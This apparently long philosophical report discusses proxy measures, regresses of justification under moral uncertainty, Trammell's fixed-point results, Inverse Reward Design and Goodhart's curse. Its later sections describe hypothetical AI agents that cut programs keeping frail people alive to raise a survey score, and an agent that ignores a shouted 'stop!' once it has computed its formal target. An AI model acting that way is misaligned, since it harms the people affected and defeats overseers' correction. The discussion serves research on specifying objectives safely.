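But whoever looks at the results needs a way to tell which ones count against the end. The cardiologists had one, because they already agreed that deaths mattered. If the officials judge the results by the survey, they will see three years of success. Dewey could answer that people recognize many troubles without a finished theory of value, as someone does when their house burns down. That seems right when the person harmed can speak up. It is less reassuring about the survey, because most of the people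 it fails have died and can't report the harm.

### Aims, methods and theories that correct one another

Larry Laudan's *Science and Values* (1984) proposes a similar kind of mutual correction for science, in which theories, methods and aims can each be used to correct the others. A theory can show that a method is unreliable or that an aim is out of reach, and successful work can reveal that scientists have been pursuing an aim they officially reject. Laudan is arguing against the view that scientists settle disputes about facts by appeal to shared methods, and disputes about methods by appeal to shared aims, but have no way to settle disputes about aims.

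One of his examples comes from the eighteenth century, when many scientists said that science should avoid speculation about things nobody can observe. But some of the most successful new theories relied on invisible fluids and particles. Their defenders eventually changed the official aim to allow such theories rather than give them up.

Cíntora writes in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* that Laudan requires aims to be consistent with one another and not utopian. An aim is utopian if logic or the laws of nature rule it out, if nobody can state it clearly, or if nobody can tell when they have achieved it.

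Cíntora thinks Laudan's ban on utopian aims excludes too much. Socrates died for an ideal of integrity that no human could fully achieve, and scientists seek simplicity without being able to define it. People can approach an ideal they cannot define by getting rid of what clearly falls short of it. Cíntora also complains that the ban would make a Soviet dissident of the 1950s irrational. That charge seems unfair, because neither logic nor the laws of nature ruled out political freedom in the Soviet Union, however unlikely it looked.

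The ban would allow the health department to aim at the survey score, which is clear, achievable and easy to check, but not at the true value V, because nobody can state it. A department that followed the rule strictly would keep the proxy and discard what the proxy stands for. The other half of Laudan's account is more useful here. A demographer could show that the average score rises when frail people die, which would expose the survey as a bad *method* for a department that aims at health. But if the department has come to aim at the score itself, this finding would only give it another way to raise the score.

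Cíntora's deeper objection is that the two limits are too weak to decide between aims. He imagines two sixteenth-century astronomers who share the same values but rank them differently. One puts simplicity first and prefers Copernicus, while the other puts agreement with Aristotle's physics first and keeps the Earth at the center. Both sets of aims can be consistent. Ranking the aims requires a standard of importance, which is itself a value, so the regress of justification starts again.

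To narrow the choice, Laudan also requires aims to fit the recognized achievements of a discipline, which he judges by "pre-philosophical" standards such as prediction and control. Cíntora objects that Laudan never defends these standards, and that people who start from other standards could end up with different aims. Laudan could reply that in most scientific disputes, all the parties want prediction and control. That shared aim would be enough to settle those disputes, but the method did not justify it, and a health department cannot count on so much agreement.

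### Acting under moral uncertainty

A similar regress arises for someone who must act while knowing that her moral criteria may be wrong. Suppose an official thinks it 70% likely that health policy should mainly improve how living people feel, and 30% likely that preventing deaths matters far more. She has to choose between cutting the wait for hip replacements and preventing deaths among very frail people. The table gives illustrative values (own calculations) and assumes that the two views can be compared on a common scale, which is a large assumption.

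| | Cutting waits | Preventing deaths |
|---|---|---|
| If feelings matter most (70%) | 10 | −2 |
| If preventing deaths matters most (30%) | 2 | 40 |
| Average, weighted by probability | 7.6 | 10.6 |

If she follows *My Favorite Theory*, the rule of acting on the view she thinks most likely, she will cut waits. If she instead maximizes *expected choiceworthiness*, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, she will prevent deaths. Both rules are *second-order norms*, because what they require depends on her beliefs about moral norms. If she is unsure which rule is right, she seems to need a third-order norm, and so on.

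Tarsney (2024), in *Metanormative Regress*, uses this to argue against *internalism*, the view that every norm of rational choice applies only to people who believe it, or its verdicts, to some degree. The argument has four premises:

1. A choice is rational only if some true norm permits it and that norm applies to the agent.
2. If internalism is true and the agent gives any credence to a rival norm of the same order that forbids the choice, the permitting norm applies only if a true higher-order norm also permits the choice and applies to her.
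3. At every order, a reasonable agent gives some credence to a norm that forbids the choice.
4. Reasonable agents can sometimes choose rationally.

If internalism and the first three premises are true, a reasonable agent can never choose rationally, which contradicts the fourth premise. Tarsney concludes that internalism is false. His agents are unsure of basic moral truths but have unlimited time and computing power, so they cannot stop deliberating on the grounds that further thought would take too much of either.

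An internalist could reject the third premise by citing, for example, Philip Trammell's convergence theorem, which shows that under strong assumptions the norms at sufficiently high orders agree. Andrew Sepielli suggests a way around the second premise. He distinguishes conscious uncertainty, which involves a feeling of being lost, from the kind a person has about anything she wouldn't bet her life on. He has only the latter kind about which string is which on a guitar, so he can just play a chord, but on a banjo he has to work it out. Similarly, a person may act on a norm without questioning it. Sepielli concedes that this explains how people act, but not why it is safe to ignore the chance of being wrong. Frankfurt's decisive commitment has much the same weakness.

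Tarsney's other argument against internalism does not require idealized agents. Suppose a requirement applies only to people who think it at least 50% likely that it applies to them. Someone who thinks it 47% likely that she must fund the program for frail people could then infer, with certainty, that she need not. Nobody should be able to turn a modest doubt into certainty so easily. Any theory of rational choice must allow that some people have false beliefs about what rationality requires, and must specify what it requires of them too.

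### Norms that apply whatever one believes

Brian Weatherson thinks that ordinary moral norms apply to everyone regardless of what they believe about them, so there is no need for second-order norms about how to handle uncertainty. If preventing deaths matters most, the official ought to prevent deaths, even if all her evidence favors the survey. Part of his case, as Tarsney reports it, is that applying any theory eventually means judging people who reject it in good faith. This is also true of second-order theories, so moving up a level still imposes an outside standard.

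On Weatherson's view, the mistaken criterion has no authority over what the official ought to do. But this view doesn't help her discover the mistake. He can answer that telling people what is right and helping them find out are different tasks, and that no moral theory guarantees success at both.

Tarsney considers another problem, drawn from a case by Abelard Podgorski, more serious. You can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that is equally likely to lead to a red or a blue outcome. You are evenly divided between two moral theories. On one, red is worth 1 and blue is worth −2, and on the other these values are reversed. The gamble has an expected value of −0.5 on either theory, so the safe option is better on both.

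Now suppose that the outcome will be red if the theory that favors red is true, and blue if the other theory is true. This might happen if a perfectly reliable moral expert chose the color. The gamble is then certain to be worth 1. Yet under the true moral theory, whichever it is, you should still take the safe option, because the theory doesn't account for your uncertainty about morality. Tarsney considers this objection nearly decisive. Such perfect links between moral truth and events must be very rare, but a general theory of rational choice should give the right answer in such cases too.

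His own solution stops the regress one level higher. He gives unconditional force to the *enkratic principle*, roughly that people should act on their beliefs about what they have most reason to do. For cases of uncertainty, he uses the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which gives the right answer in Podgorski's case. What it is rational for people to do therefore depends on their beliefs about morality but not on their beliefs about rationality.

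Tarsney defends this compromise, which may look arbitrary, by arguing that rationality consists in responding appropriately to one's beliefs about reasons. Believing that a choice is rational differs from believing that there are reasons for it, so only beliefs about reasons need to count. The argument works if one accepts that account of rationality, which an internalist probably won't. Even so, the stopping point follows from a view of rationality, not from a decision to stop asking for justification.

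In the example above, the mistaken view has less influence under Tarsney's rule than under My Favorite Theory. The official switches to preventing deaths once she thinks it more than 24% likely that this matters most, while under My Favorite Theory the threshold is 50%. If she thinks it only 1% likely, she still mistakenly cuts waits under Tarsney's rule (own calculations). The rule also doesn't correct a mistake about the rule itself. Tarsney uses expected choiceworthiness mainly because it is familiar, and says that he leans toward a somewhat different version of the principle.

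### Choosing a method for a machine

A norm can apply to people who have never heard of it, but someone who builds a decision-making system has to pick a rule and implement it. Robinson (2025), in *The AI-design regress*, asks how to design AI systems that make moral decisions affecting us, given that people disagree about which decisions are right and which methods would produce them. She argues that designers should avoid arbitrary choices, and that this requirement leads to a regress like the one about moral uncertainty.

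Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to allocate scarce beds. Some people would give priority to the patients who stand to gain the most years of life, and others to the sickest. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes three ways of handling moral disagreement: designers can apply a moral theory or related principles and largely ignore the details of the disagreement, look for a compromise, or treat people's opinions as evidence of what is right. Each method may allocate the beds differently, and people who disagree about beds are likely to disagree about methods too. Any further method for choosing among the three would be open to the same kind of dispute.

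Robinson argues that existing strategies for stopping the parallel regress give designers verdicts that are either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement. For example, if designers simply build in a rule to maximize expected choiceworthiness, people who think that tiny chances of enormous moral losses shouldn't dominate a decision can ask why the designers chose that rule over theirs. If the designers instead follow Weatherson and aim for a system that does what is actually right, the stopping point isn't arbitrary, but they don't know how to program such a system. Robinson proposes a new strategy that she argues is better.

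Avoiding arbitrariness is a sensible aim for people who have to design something before the philosophical dispute ends, but it doesn't guarantee a correct criterion. The hospital could consult widely, publish its reasons, and still adopt a measure that leaves out patients who die.

Another response is to justify the choice politically. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that people are uncertain which norms are correct, whether any are objectively correct, whether there is a single correct set, and how anyone could know. Proof that the designers' norms were correct would justify imposing them. Without it, another justification is needed, which supporters of democratic methods hope to provide by giving everyone affected a say.

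Steingrüber and Baum also argue that common training methods do not fill this gap. Training a system on people's ratings or on a written list of principles puts norms into the system, but someone still has to choose whose ratings or which principles to use. They could do so by a vote or by consulting experts.

One argument for a vote is Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. If each voter has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99% of the time. But if the survey has misled people so that each has only a 45% chance, those figures fall to about 16% and less than 0.1% (own calculations), so adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The argument also assumes that there is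 a correct answer, which Steingrüber and Baum note may conflict with the uncertainty that made a vote attractive.

A fair procedure might still give people a reason to accept a result they think is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for democratic methods is that they prevent illegitimate coercion, though they think this argument faces serious challenges. If the argument succeeds, the hospital would have the right to use a criterion chosen democratically, but no assurance that the criterion is sound. People can also disagree about whether to vote, deliberate or choose representatives by lot.

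The regress reappears when an AI agent checks its own work. *A Regress Argument Concerning Autonomous Self-Correction in AI Agents* (2026) notes that a self-correcting agent must assess its performance against some benchmark, and that it can fail at this assessment too. An agent that corrected all its failures would therefore have to assess its assessments, and so on without end, which no finite system can do. The paper considers several ways to avoid the regress: relying on feedback from the environment, treating some capacities as basic, tolerating imperfect correction, or changing what "self-correction" means. It concludes that each has a drawback. The AI researcher Abram Demski has proposed agents that could accept correction at every level instead of treating one level as final.

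Tolerating imperfect correction seems the most practical choice, and it may be harmless if the remaining faults are small and unrelated. It would be much less safe for an agent that managed the health department's budget and used the survey as its benchmark. Whenever a program lowered the survey average by keeping frail people alive, the agent would treat the drop as a fault in its own performance and cut the program.

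## When uncertainty about criteria at every level still gives an answer

Most of the responses to the regress so far exempt some norm from doubt or accept that some errors will remain. An agent might instead be unsure at every level, keep asking what to do about that uncertainty, and find that the answers converge.

Sepielli (2014), in *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do When You…*, describes someone who needs such an answer. Solomon must decide whether to jail Norman, a murderer whose punishment would serve no practical purpose. Solomon thinks retribution is probably a good enough reason to jail him, though a weak one. But it may be no reason at all, in which case he would be caging a person for nothing. Solomon reads in a book on moral uncertainty that he should hedge. On this view, jailing Norman is more likely to be right, but Solomon should free him because wrongly jailing him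 would be so much worse than wrongly freeing him. Solomon thinks hedging is crazy. He decides it is rational to do whatever is most likely to be right, and jails Norman.

The book's author could reply that her theory is true whether or not Solomon believes it. Sepielli is not entirely convinced, because what is rational for a person is supposed to depend on how things look to that person. But if Solomon's doubts about hedging matter, the regress begins, since people can doubt "meta-rules" as well as moral rules, as Sepielli points out in *Should You Look Before You Leap*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine.

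Sepielli hoped that each level of uncertainty would eliminate more options. If Solomon had 26 options, his uncertainty about morality might eliminate eight of them, and asking what to do given that uncertainty might eliminate eleven more. Eliminated options would never return. In a 2019 draft of his paper on the regress, Tarsney notes that Sepielli did not fully endorse this idea, and doubts that it would help. Someone who, at every level, gives some credence to a norm permitting each option will never eliminate any. Even if the list shrinks to three options and stays there, it doesn't follow that any of them is permissible.

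In *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, Philip Trammell (2021) tracks the options' scores instead of a list of surviving options, and proves that the scores converge under certain conditions.

### Scores at every level

Trammell starts with an act's choiceworthiness in each possible state of the world. Suppose the health department is considering a new screening program that is equally likely to achieve its full benefit (worth 1) or none (worth 0). To compare it with other programs, an official needs a level-1 rule, usually called a decision theory, to turn these values into a single score. Taking the average gives 0.5, while looking only at the worst case gives 0.

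If she is unsure which level-1 rule is correct, she needs a level-2 rule to combine the possible level-1 scores. If she is also unsure about the level-2 rule, she needs a level-3 rule, and so on. She wants to know the program's *subjective choiceworthiness*, which is how good a choice it is for someone with exactly her beliefs, including her doubts about the rules.

Trammell defines an act's score at each level as the subjective choiceworthiness it would have for someone who faced the same possible scores from the level below but knew the correct rule for combining them. An agent can therefore give credence to a rule without giving the same credence to the choice it recommends. In one of his illustrations, an agent has 50% credence in each of two level-1 rules. One ranks three acts A, B, C from best to worst, and the other ranks them C, B, A. She is certain of a level-2 rule that, given those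 credences, ranks them B, C, A. She therefore thinks it 50% likely that the correct level-1 rule ranks A first, but she is certain that A is the worst choice for her.

### A risky program and a safe one

Trammell's main example uses two rules, and the agent gives each a credence of 50% at every level. One rule takes the average, and the other, more cautious rule takes the midpoint between the average and the lowest possible score. In the health department example, the official must choose between the screening program and an established program that is certain to deliver a third of the full benefit.

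At level 1, averaging gives the screening program 1/2, and the cautious rule gives it 1/4, the midpoint between 1/2 and 0. At level 2, the official treats 1/2 and 1/4 as equally likely to be the correct level-1 score. Averaging then gives 3/8, and the cautious rule gives 5/16, the midpoint between 3/8 and the lower score of 1/4. Each further level reduces the gap between the two scores to a quarter of its size, and both approach 1/3. The established program scores 1/3 under both rules at every level, so the two programs are equally good choices for her.

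At every finite level, averaging favors the screening program and the cautious rule favors the established one, so neither program ever drops off the list of options. Trammell concludes that the regress can have a solution even if that list never shrinks in the way Sepielli hoped.

### Why the range shrinks to a point

The first theorem says that every act in a finite set has a definite subjective choiceworthiness if six conditions hold:

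- The agent gives credence to only finitely many rules.
- Each rule is *complete*, meaning that it gives every act a score whatever the possible scores from the level below.
- Each rule is *continuous*, meaning that slight changes in those scores change its own score only slightly.
- All the scores are on one *cardinal* scale, on which the sizes of differences are meaningful.
- The *Dominance Principle* is true. If the possible scores of an act at some level are not all equal, its subjective choiceworthiness lies strictly between the lowest and the highest.
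- The *Analog Principle* is true. The correct rule is the same at every level.

Trammell bases the Analog Principle on an argument by the philosopher William MacAskill that we should treat uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about norms alike. A person can be unsure what to do without knowing whether the uncertainty is about facts or norms, so it would be odd if the right response depended on which it was.

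The Dominance Principle also restricts which rules the agent can consistently give credence to. Each rule must produce a score strictly inside the range of scores from the level below, unless that range is a single point. So the lowest score rises and the highest falls as she goes up the levels.

This is not quite enough, because the range between the lowest and highest scores can shrink at every level without approaching zero. Suppose one level removes a quarter of the range, the next removes a ninth of what is left, the next a sixteenth, and so on, with each denominator the next square number. The range never falls below half its original size (own calculation).

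Continuity and the Analog Principle rule this out. Suppose the lowest score rose toward 0.4 and the highest fell toward 0.6, without either reaching its limit. If the scores were exactly at those limits, the next level would raise the lowest score above 0.4 by some definite amount. The agent uses the same rules at every level, and small changes in the scores change the results only slightly. So once the scores are close enough to their limits, the next level must also raise the lowest score above 0.4, which contradicts the assumption that it never reaches 0.4.

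A second theorem does not assume continuity or the Analog Principle. If a gap remains after all the finite levels, people might propose different ways to resolve it, such as splitting the difference. Trammell treats these proposals as rules at a new level above all the finite ones. Further levels follow, numbered by transfinite ordinals. If every level has finitely many complete rules and the Dominance Principle holds, no gap can persist through all the levels, because any remaining gap would have to shrink again at some higher level.

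### A definite answer can still be mistaken

The official's answer depends on how much credence she gives each rule. The table shows the screening program's lower and upper scores when her credence in averaging is 40%, 50% or 60% at every level. The 50% case is from Trammell, and the other two were calculated for this report.

| Level | 40% in averaging | 50% in averaging | 60% in averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
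| 1 | 0.250 to 0.500 | 0.250 to 0.500 | 0.250 to 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.300 to 0.350 | 0.313 to 0.375 | 0.325 to 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.310 to 0.320 | 0.328 to 0.344 | 0.348 to 0.370 |
| 4 | 0.312 to 0.314 | 0.332 to 0.336 | 0.354 to 0.361 |
| Limit | 0.3125 | 0.333 | 0.357 |

If p is her credence in averaging, the limit is 1/(4 − 2p). The established program is worth 0.333, so she should choose the screening program if p is above 50% and the established one if it is below. A modest error in her credence can reverse the choice. At 40% and at 60%, the two rules agree from level 3 onward about which program is better. This agreement only reflects the credence she started with, though it might reassure her. If averaging is the correct rule, the screening program is worth 0.5, but an official with a credence of 40% will reject it with both rules in agreement.

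Trammell would not see this as an objection, since he is asking what an agent ought to do given her beliefs, and people with different beliefs may have to act differently. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether her criteria are sound, because the scores can converge and give her a definite answer even if her beliefs are wrong.

The process also can't correct an error that affects all her starting values, because an act's final score must lie within their range. Suppose the official considers several ways to value a program for very frail people, but takes them all from the well-being survey, and they put its value between −2 and 1. If its true value is 40, no number of levels will bring her score above 1.

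### Rules that refuse to compromise

The worst-case rule, which gives each act its lowest possible score, violates the Dominance Principle. Trammell calls rules that violate the principle *stubborn* and rules that satisfy it *compromising*. He shows that a stubborn rule can determine what an agent should do even if she thinks the rule is very unlikely to be correct.

In Trammell's example, one act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 0. The other is certain to be worth 0.0001. The agent has 99% credence in averaging and 1% credence in the worst-case rule at every level. At level 1, the first act scores 0.99 under averaging and 0 under the worst-case rule. At level 2, averaging includes that 0 with a weight of 1%, so the act's score under averaging falls to 0.9801. Each further level reduces the score by another 1%. It is below 0.5 after 69 levels and below 0.0001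 after 917 (own calculations). The limit is 0, so the agent should prefer a certain 0.0001 to a 99% chance of 1. If the second act were worth exactly 0, the two would tie. Trammell finds both conclusions deeply counterintuitive.

The scores do converge in this case. Trammell points out that his proofs still work, with slight changes, if all the stubborn rules at a given level pull in the same direction. The regress then has a definite solution, though perhaps one that hardly anyone would accept.

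If stubborn rules pull scores in opposite directions, there may be no solution. An agent who gives some credence to the worst-case rule at every level could reasonably give some to a best-case rule too. The worst-case rule always scores the first act at 0 and the best-case rule always scores it at 1, so the range of scores never shrinks.

Trammell's encouraging reply is that compromise can be "infectious" too. Even if almost every level has stubborn rules, the range will still shrink to a point as long as levels with only compromising rules keep turning up, however rarely. This helps when stubborn rules clash, but it may not help with the first problem, because the compromise may come too late. If the agent were certain of averaging at level 10, the first act would end with a score of 0.90, but if she were not certain of it until level 1,000, the score would be about 0.00004 and she would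 still choose the other act (own calculations). Trammell suggests that the compromising levels might be only among the transfinite ones, but by then the score has gone to 0.

Trammell doubts that he can give stubborn rules no credence at all. Tarsney adds that the conditions also exclude some rules that philosophers take seriously. One is My Favorite Theory, which is not compromising because it adopts the score of the most probable theory even when that score is the highest or lowest available. If an agent gives it some credence, her scores may still converge, but the theorems no longer guarantee that they will.

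Trammell's approach therefore still requires certainty. Weatherson and Tarsney exempt a particular norm from the agent's doubts, while Trammell asks the agent to be certain of weaker principles that leave open which rule is correct. He concedes that people may rarely or never have such certainty.

### One scale for everything

Trammell assumes that subjective choiceworthiness is cardinal and defends this with an example. Suppose you have injured your back and can see a doctor, see a very slightly less competent doctor, or stay at home. It seems meaningful to say that the first two options are closer in choiceworthiness than the last two. He also argues that if the regress must have some solution, the fact that a cardinal scale provides one counts in its favor. This argument is weaker if Weatherson or Tarsney is right, because the regress would then have a solution that doesn't depend on Trammell's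 scale.

All the levels share the same scale, because Trammell defines every score by the subjective choiceworthiness it would lead to if the agent knew the score was correct. A case from MacAskill shows what can happen without a shared scale. An agent thinks there is an 18/23 chance that act B is better than act A by 1, and a 5/23 chance that A is better than B by 4. She has a credence of 18/23 in averaging and 5/23 in a rule that averages the square root of each act's lead over the other. Averaging puts A ahead by 2/23, and the square-root rule puts B ahead by 8/23.

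If only the ratio between these leads matters, she can multiply both by 11.5, which turns them into 1 and 4. She then has her original problem with the acts swapped. At the next level they swap back, so if she rescales every time, the scores never converge.

Trammell replies that she may not rescale one level without rescaling the others. He also rejects the square-root rule as incoherent, because its results depend on the unit of measurement. In the original units, it gives A half the score that averaging does. If she measures everything in units four times as large, the two rules give A the same score. This seems a good reason to exclude that rule, but it doesn't show that the views people actually hold can share a scale.

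Moral views are the hardest case. Tarsney objects that many moral theories rank options without measuring how much better one is than another, or leave some options unranked. Even if two views assign numbers, someone has to decide how to convert between their scales. The official who was 70% confident that feelings matter most, and 30% confident that preventing deaths does, chose to prevent deaths when she averaged the two views. If she had made every number on the second view 30% smaller, she would have cut waiting times instead (own calculation). Trammell's results apply to her only if she already knows the right conversion.

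The order in which an agent deals with different kinds of uncertainty can also matter. Trammell considers an agent who is certain of an unusual rule that gives each act its second-lowest possible score. Suppose she is unsure which of three moral views is correct and which of three states the world is in, so there are nine combinations. Act A is worth 4 in seven of them, 1 in another and 2 in the last. The two combinations where A is worth less than 4 differ in both moral view and state. Act B is worth 3 in all nine (own example, reproducing Trammell's totals).

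If she applies the rule to all nine combinations at once, A scores 2 and she should choose B. If she applies it first to the three states under each moral view, A scores 4 under every view. Applying it again to the three views gives A a final score of 4, and she should choose A. She is certain of the rule but still needs a way to choose between these procedures.

### How far up does a real person have to go?

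Trammell deliberately leaves aside the limits of human reasoning. No health official has a view about the correct level-8 rule, let alone the transfinite ones. Tarsney also objects that even an ideal reasoner might give credence to infinitely many rules. If their scores had no upper limit, there might be no highest score to bring down, and the range might never narrow to a single value.

The Analog Principle makes the official's task easier, since one set of credences covers every level. In the example with the two programs, she can find the limit with a little algebra, without working through the levels one by one. Trammell argues more generally that some finite proof of the answer must exist, because the answer follows logically from a finite problem. But she may not be able to find that proof, and if her credences are mistaken, she will repeat the mistake at every level.

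If her credences did vary between levels, the higher ones would hardly matter in that example. The two scores are less than 0.001 apart by level 5, so a mistake about a later rule could change the result only slightly (own calculation). Unless the programs are almost tied, she could think carefully about the first few levels and ignore the rest.

In the example with the worst-case rule, the higher levels matter as much as the lower ones, because each takes off another 1%. An agent who stopped after ten levels would give the act that is 99% likely to be worth 1 a score between 0 and 0.90. Even if she simply took the midpoint, she would choose that act. If she continued for a thousand levels, every rule she considered would favor the act worth 0.0001 (own calculations). Most people would think that stopping early served her better, but she would need some criterion for stopping at ten levels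 and not at a thousand.

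## Agents that treat their objective as an estimate

An agent that resolves its doubts level by level still keeps any mistake in the values it starts from. Its designer could instead have it treat the stated objective as evidence about what people want, and act cautiously where that evidence is weak. The health department's agent would then treat "raise the survey score" as evidence about the true value V. This protects people only if the agent is uncertain in the cases where the survey score and V diverge.

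### Reading a reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for this. Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly, driving on dirt instead of grass where it can. She has maps of grass, dirt and targets in mind when she writes a *reward function*, which scores whatever the robot might do. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice never thought about. The score for crossing lava is therefore arbitrary, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

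A reward function that penalized lava would have produced the same driving on Alice's maps. Her choice is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot should remain as unsure about it as before.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the setting they have in mind. Let w be a candidate for the true reward, and let v(w) be the average value, according to w, of the behavior that the written reward produces in training. The probability that Alice would write this reward if w were true is

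exp(β × v(w)) / Z(w).

Here β measures how reliably she picks good rewards, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. Multiplying by the prior probability of w and rescaling so that the results sum to 1 gives the *posterior*, the probability of each candidate given the reward she wrote.

Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards, one that sends the robot around the grass and one that sends it across. If she dislikes grass, going around is worth 2 more. If she doesn't, going across is worth 1 more because it is shorter. She writes the reward that sends the robot around, and β is 1. For simplicity, assume lava is either terrible or wonderful, and all four combinations start out equally likely (own calculations).

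| Candidate true reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes grass, lava terrible | 25% | 38% |
| Dislikes grass, lava wonderful | 25% | 38% |
| Indifferent to grass, lava terrible | 25% | 12% |
| Indifferent to grass, lava wonderful | 25% | 12% |

The probability that Alice dislikes grass rises from 50% to 77%, while the probability that lava is terrible stays at 50%. Raising β to 3 would make the robot trust the designer more, and the first probability would be 95%. The second would still be 50%, because more trust makes the robot surer only about things that her training maps could test.

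### Planning for the worst case

The robot still has to decide whether to cross the lava. Suppose a shortcut saves time worth 1 but crosses one patch of lava, which is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10. Compared with a detour, the shortcut is worth either −9 or +11, an average of +1, so a robot that maximizes the average will take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average reward is the same as planning with a single known reward, so the robot's uncertainty has no further effect.

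Their robot instead samples candidate rewards from the posterior and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. The shortcut's worst case is −9, so the robot takes the detour.

This rule needs a reference point. If we measure everything relative to the shortcut, the detour is worth +9 or −11. Its worst case is now −11, so the same rule picks the shortcut, even though neither the lava nor the robot's beliefs have changed (own calculation). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the best was the average of what the robot would have encountered in training. That makes familiar terrain the default, which seems sensible for a delivery robot, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. The designer therefore has to choose another criterion without help from the posterior.

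In the experiments, 5% of the test map was lava and the training map had none. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. The cautious robot avoided the lava, while a robot that took the reward literally often did not. In another version, two sensors agreed throughout training, but in the test one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. The cautious robot went to targets on which both sensors agreed, and the literal robot often did not. Harder versions had no indicator for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. The cautious robot still did well when the reward was based directly on those numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The classifier could label lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had to infer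 the true reward from behavior planned on the classifier's labels, which was harder.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They suggest asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) does this by having the designer compare reward functions, which narrows down the true one. That should help with lava once someone thinks to include it in a question.

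An agent using this method for the health department would ask which goals the officials had in mind when they chose the survey. If they were thinking only of ordinary campaigns and clinics, the agent should be wary of free sedatives. But suppose they had also considered programs for very frail people and hadn't noticed that the survey counts against those programs. The method assumes that officials who cared about frail people would probably have chosen a different measure, so the agent will infer that they don't care much, and a higher β will make it more certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list biased errors by designers as a problem for later work.

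They also say that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. For example, if the robot sees only the color of each square and considers only rewards that are simple sums of color values, those rewards may all fail to describe what Alice wants.

### When the agent stops being unsure

Arbital's entry on Goodhart's curse argues that this kind of caution may disappear as an agent learns. Goodhart's curse is Yudkowsky's name for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. The argument adds a third quantity to V and U, the *formal target* T, which is what the designers have told the agent to estimate and serve, exactly as they defined it. U is the agent's current estimate of T, and the designers hope that T matches V.

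Evidence brings U closer to T, so estimation errors tend to disappear. It doesn't reduce any gap between T and V, because the agent isn't estimating V. Suppose T typically differs from V by 1, and each observation of T has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3. The table shows what happens as the agent averages more observations (own calculations).

| Observations | Error the agent expects | Actual typical error |
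|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.0 |

Learning cuts the agent's actual error by two thirds, but its estimate of that error goes from nearly right to too small by a factor of about 33. A cautious agent avoids options whose value it is unsure of, so by the end it no longer avoids the options where T and V differ.

In Arbital's example, the designers define human values, T, in terms of human brains. While the agent knows little about brains, it treats what people say and do as evidence about T, so it takes into account a warning not to kill the housecat. Later it scans a brain in complete detail and works out T exactly. T, as defined, is highest when people are given heroin. When somebody shouts "stop!", the agent's estimate doesn't change, because the shout tells it nothing new about T. The definition was wrong from the beginning, but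 people were protected from the error while the agent was still uncertain about T and took their warnings into account.

The designers might choose a T that even a very capable agent could never determine. If nothing can reduce the agent's uncertainty, a shout can't either, so the agent will ignore protests from the start. The designers might instead make the agent so cautious that it never underestimates how far U could be from V. According to Arbital, such an agent might never act, or its programmers might tire of waiting and switch off the caution in cases that looked safe. Any mistake about which cases are safe could then be exploited.

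The argument is sound, but it leaves open how large the gap between T and V is likely to be and whether optimizing T would find the worst parts of it. Earlier results on light-tailed errors show that a high-scoring option can still be very good when the gap is moderate. Arbital concedes that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. The argument is strongest against treating the agent's uncertainty as a permanent safeguard.

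### Building the known flaws into the objective

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong is more optimistic. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, he argues that ordinary maximization of expected utility can work well if the agent accounts for everything its designers know, including what they are unsure about. He imagines 1,005 things that people might care about, all of which start at zero and can't go lower. Suppose people certainly care about five of them and also about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. The agent has a budget of 1,000, and spending x on anything produces √x of it.

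An agent that counts only the five known items spends 200 on each and achieves a V of 71. An agent that also gives each of the others a 10% chance of mattering spends about 67 on each known item and 0.67 on each of the others. It achieves a V of 122, whichever 100 of the uncertain items turn out to matter (own calculations).

The gain depends on diminishing returns. If spending x produced x of an item, the agent would put its whole budget into the five certain items, as if it had never considered the rest. That may be the right decision, since pursuing a proxy isn't always a mistake. *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a gambler who doesn't know which lever pays out and never sees the result. The gambler's best policy is to pull the lever most likely to pay out.

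It also depends on the agent's figures. If the agent believed that only 10 of the 1,000 uncertain items mattered, V would be 84 (own calculation). An item missing from the list would get nothing. In this example, such an item is already at its minimum and can't get worse, but very frail people have something to lose if the department's agent leaves them off its list.

A second post, *All I know is Goodhart*, considers an agent with much less information. In this report's notation, which swaps Armstrong's letters for the true value and the proxy, the true value is

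V = U + W,

where W is an unknown correction. If any correction is exactly as likely as its opposite, W averages zero and the agent will simply maximize U. But people who invoke Goodhart's law usually mean something stronger, namely that maximizing U leads to a lower V than some default policy would. Substituting U + W for V, this means that

(W under the default) − (W under maximizing U) > (U under maximizing U) − (U under the default).

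All four terms are averages. The right side can't be negative, because no policy scores higher on U than the one that maximizes it. So the inequality rules out more than half of the possible corrections, and those that remain count against the policy that maximizes U. A more capable agent can raise U further, so the inequality rules out more corrections.

Armstrong justifies this asymmetry with the example of a nail factory that uses the number of straight pieces of metal as its proxy. The true value might well be the number of real nails. The opposite correction would make the true value twice the number of straight pieces of metal minus the number of real nails, which nobody wants.

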